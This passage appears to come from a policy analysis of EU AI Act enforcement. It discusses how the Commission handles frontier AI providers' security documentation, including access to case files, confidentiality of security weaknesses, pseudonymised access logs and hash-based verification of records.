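The words "to the extent necessary" leave room for safer arrangements. The provider could keep recording which account connected, when, and how much data it moved, but leave out the questions and answers. If that still revealed too much, the provider's system could encrypt the log so that only the Commission could decrypt it, and investigators could read it after an incident. The provider could also keep its limits on how fast data leaves, since a limit can work without recording anything. The Implementing Regulation doesn't require any of these precautions, or require the Commission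 to keep its own log.

Disabling the logs would often defeat the purpose of a security test. An alarm test, for example, works only if the provider's monitoring runs as usual.

### Who can read the case file

Once the Commission has sent a provider its preliminary findings, the provider can ask to see the evidence in the file to defend itself. Most of that evidence will probably be the provider's own documents, which it already has. The risk is that the provider could also see security details in documents from other companies.

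The Commission might try to show that one provider's security is inadequate by comparing it with that of two competitors, and put the competitors' attack-exercise reports in the file. The accused provider needs to be able to challenge the comparison, but the competitors will want to keep their weaknesses secret.

Under the European Commission's rules, the provider itself receives only the documents mentioned in the findings, with business secrets removed. A small number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts working for it can normally read the whole file without redactions. Internal documents of the Commission and other authorities are excluded. The following safeguards apply:

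- The provider must give the Commission the advisers' names in advance, and none of them may be its employees.
- The advisers may not show the documents to anyone who has not signed the terms of disclosure, and may use them only for the case and related proceedings.
- An adviser who goes to work for the provider, or for another company in the same markets, during the investigation or the three years after it must tell the Commission and give an assurance that they no longer have access to the documents.
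- The Commission sets the technical means and duration of access, and can make the advisers read some or all of the documents at its own premises.

Arrangements like this are familiar to competition lawyers and probably work for commercial secrets such as prices. Security secrets are harder to protect, because advisers can't deliberately forget a weakness they have read about, and a dishonest adviser could leak it in a single sentence. Hackers also target law firms. The Implementing Regulation requires the Commission to assess the information security of its own experts, but has no equivalent rule for the provider's advisers. The Commission could use the terms of disclosure to fill this gap, most simply by keeping the sensitive documents in a reading room.

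In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold a document even from the outside advisers, or give them a partly redacted version. To do so, it must find that the likely harm to the party that submitted the document outweighs the importance of the full document for the defence. A document describing an unrepaired route to a competitor's weights seems a strong candidate. However, the Commission weighs only the harm to that party under this test, not the harm to everyone else if a thief used the route to steal a dangerous model.

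The Commission can also set a deadline for a company to identify each business secret in its documents and justify keeping it confidential. If the company misses the deadline, the Commission may treat the information as non-confidential. If the Commission rejects a confidentiality claim, the company has one week to object. It then receives a reasoned decision at least a week before disclosure.

Anyone who volunteers documents for such proceedings is taken to agree that the provider's side may get access to them under these rules. This could discourage an independent cloud host, whose help is voluntary, from cooperating with the AI Office. The Commission can avoid much of the problem by building its case on the accused provider's own records.

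### How much detail should providers send?

Providers have argued that detailed documentation is a risk. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, an industry paper on the Code published in the German parliament's lobby register, raised concerns about confidentiality, trade secrets and "information hazards", meaning facts that are dangerous in the wrong hands. Its examples mostly concerned how companies design and train models. On security, it asked for less prescriptive rules on protecting weights. It also proposed replacing six-monthly "adherence and adequacy assessments" with reports on updates to a company's Framework, and updating Model Reports only after major shifts in a model's risks. The intrusions of 2026 have strengthened the general argument since the paper appeared, because hackers could steal any details that providers send to the Commission.

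A report that leaves out everything useful to a thief usually leaves out what an inspector needs too. For example, the statement "The company restricts access to authorised staff" is safe to store anywhere because it is vague, but that also makes it almost impossible to disprove. Providers with weak security would benefit most from a rule that let them leave out the details, and the AI Office could not tell them from providers that withheld details only out of caution.

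Some critics think the law already leans too far towards secrecy. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argued that Article 78 sets a disproportionately high threshold for regulators because the Act doesn't define "strictly necessary". A provider could use that phrase to contest a request for every log from the past year. It would have a weaker case against a request for one access list that could show whether a specific claim was false, because a vaguer document couldn't show this. The phrase may do more good than harm if it leads officials to make narrow requests, which are harder to contest and leave the AI Office holding less information that could be stolen.

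The AI Office can often check a claim without storing the most dangerous details. For example, a provider could replace employees' names with codes, giving each person the same code in the access list, the logs and the approval records. Officials could still find someone who appears in the logs but not on the list, or who approved their own request. They would ask for a name only when they found a problem. Anyone who stole the files would not know which employees to target.

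Officials could also read sensitive documents on the provider's own terminals and take away only their notes. Article 91 doesn't provide for this, so the provider would have to agree, but a provider worried about leaks in Brussels has good reason to do so. However, officials would have less time with the documents and couldn't easily compare them with other companies' records. If they found a breach of the Act, they would still need copies as evidence for a fine.

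An official who leaves the documents with the provider also needs to know that nobody will edit them afterwards. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file, can help because changing even one character of the file produces a different code. In practice, nobody can recover a long log from its hash or write a different log with the same hash.

The provider could keep its access logs and send the AI Office only a hash of each month's log. If a dispute arose two years later, officials could ask for the log, recalculate the hash and see whether it matched. The provider would have to agree to keep the logs that long. A match would prove that the file had not changed since the provider sent the hash, but not that the file was accurate. Officials would still have to compare it with other records.
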